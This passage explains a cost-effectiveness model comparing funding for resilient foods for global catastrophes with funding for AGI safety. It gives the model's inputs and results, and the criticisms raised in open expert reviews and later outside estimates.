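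They built one model for each cause to estimate the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar would save. Because the inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range of values and calculated the result for 32,000 random combinations. One version used Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of global catastrophic risk researchers, and the other used Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the averages for resilient foods.

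| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Chance each year of a 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortage | 13% | 0.03% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Share of a nuclear war's lasting damage that this work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
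| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |

Both versions assumed the same figures for AGI. The average existential risk was about 5% over a century, and 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived. Doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher would cost $6 million over a career and lead to 2.3 researchers in the eventual field, including the original one. The model assumed total spending of $3 billion on AGI safety and logarithmic returns for both causes.

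| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version: value relative to AGI safety | Chance that resilient foods are better | Sandberg's version: value relative to AGI safety | Chance that resilient foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, in 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over about $100 million | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

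Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, to reverse the result for the next dollar.

Neglectedness explains most of the difference between the first and last rows. People had spent less than $1 million directly on resilient foods for catastrophes, so under logarithmic returns the next dollar was worth far more than the 100 millionth would be. But ten researchers costing $200,000 each would have tripled total spending within a year and cut the value of another dollar by about two thirds.

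The allocation rule also limits total spending on resilient foods. If the last row is right, another dollar does as much good in either cause once resilient foods have received about $600 million in the survey version, or $400 million in Sandberg's, both far below the $3 billion for AGI safety. The team's companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, likewise concludes that AGI safety is more important and should receive more money in total, even though the neglected work deserves funding now.

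Denkenberger and colleagues also argue that a catastrophe must get past prevention, response and resilience before it becomes existential, so funders should usually support all three about equally. Most nuclear funding goes to prevention. They mention that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's nuclear research has dealt mainly with preventive measures, such as deterrents that would not cause a nuclear winter. Their argument is for spreading the world's effort across all three, and a small institute can help by working on the one that gets the least.

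### Criticisms of the comparison

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, asked three experts to evaluate *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The most critical review came from Alex Bates, whom *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* describes as an award-winning cost-effectiveness analyst.

Bates was surprised that the paper relied on logarithmic returns without testing any other pattern. He argued that if the money pays for inventing a food, early spending may achieve nothing until the invention is complete. The authors replied that some early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. A different returns curve for resilient foods could greatly change the first and last rows of the results, but not the middle one, which depends only on the programme's total cost and benefit.

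The cost estimate is a more serious weakness. Bates thought it obviously absurd that $86 million could prevent so much of the damage from a nuclear war, especially when the model assumed that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that their figure was probably too low. If the programme cost ten times as much, its average value would fall to twice that of AGI safety in the survey version and would equal that of AGI safety in Sandberg's.

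He also objected that the paper did not discount future benefits. Discounting would reduce the value of both causes, so its effect on the comparison is harder to predict.

Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied, and two of them had co-written the paper. Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, also a co-author, though his colleagues say he had not seen the other version's inputs. Most of the authors were associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that works on resilient foods and could gain funding from the result. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, considered this kind of self-advocacy common and partly unavoidable, because the people who know a subject well enough to analyse it often work on it.

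Anca Hanea, an expert on modelling uncertainty, questioned whether the two risks were independent. The authors accepted that a nuclear war could affect AI development, and that AI in military command systems could change the chance of war.

The assumed damage from nuclear war probably matters most. Sandberg's averages imply that nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 3.5% over a century, 35 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk. The survey's averages imply a reduction of more than 20%. The model's figure for AGI is about half of Ord's, so using Ord's figures for both risks would divide the ratios in Sandberg's version by about 70. With those figures, the next dollar in 2022 would still have done slightly more good on resilient foods than on AGI safety, but the average dollar of the resilient foods programme would have done only about a seventh as much good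 as one spent on AGI safety. Ord's nuclear figure leaves out lasting damage that falls short of an existential catastrophe, so the fair comparison probably lies between these results.

An outside estimate is much less favourable to resilient foods than the original model. Buhl's *Speedrun*, a quick study of pilot projects for scaling up production, estimated that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $260 million, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central estimate works out to $2.6 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. In a 2026 discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, a website that ranks philanthropists, an ALLFED contributor said the original model's median cost for the same one-in-a-million reduction through AGI safety was $2.5 million.

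The contributor acknowledged that outside analyses rate the two causes closer to equal. ALLFED has also spent more since 2022, which lowers the value of the next dollar there, while AI safety will probably receive far more than the $3 billion in the model. The contributor thought these and other changes roughly cancelled out. If the two causes are about equal, an institute's choice between them should depend mainly on whether its ten people know more about food production or machine learning.
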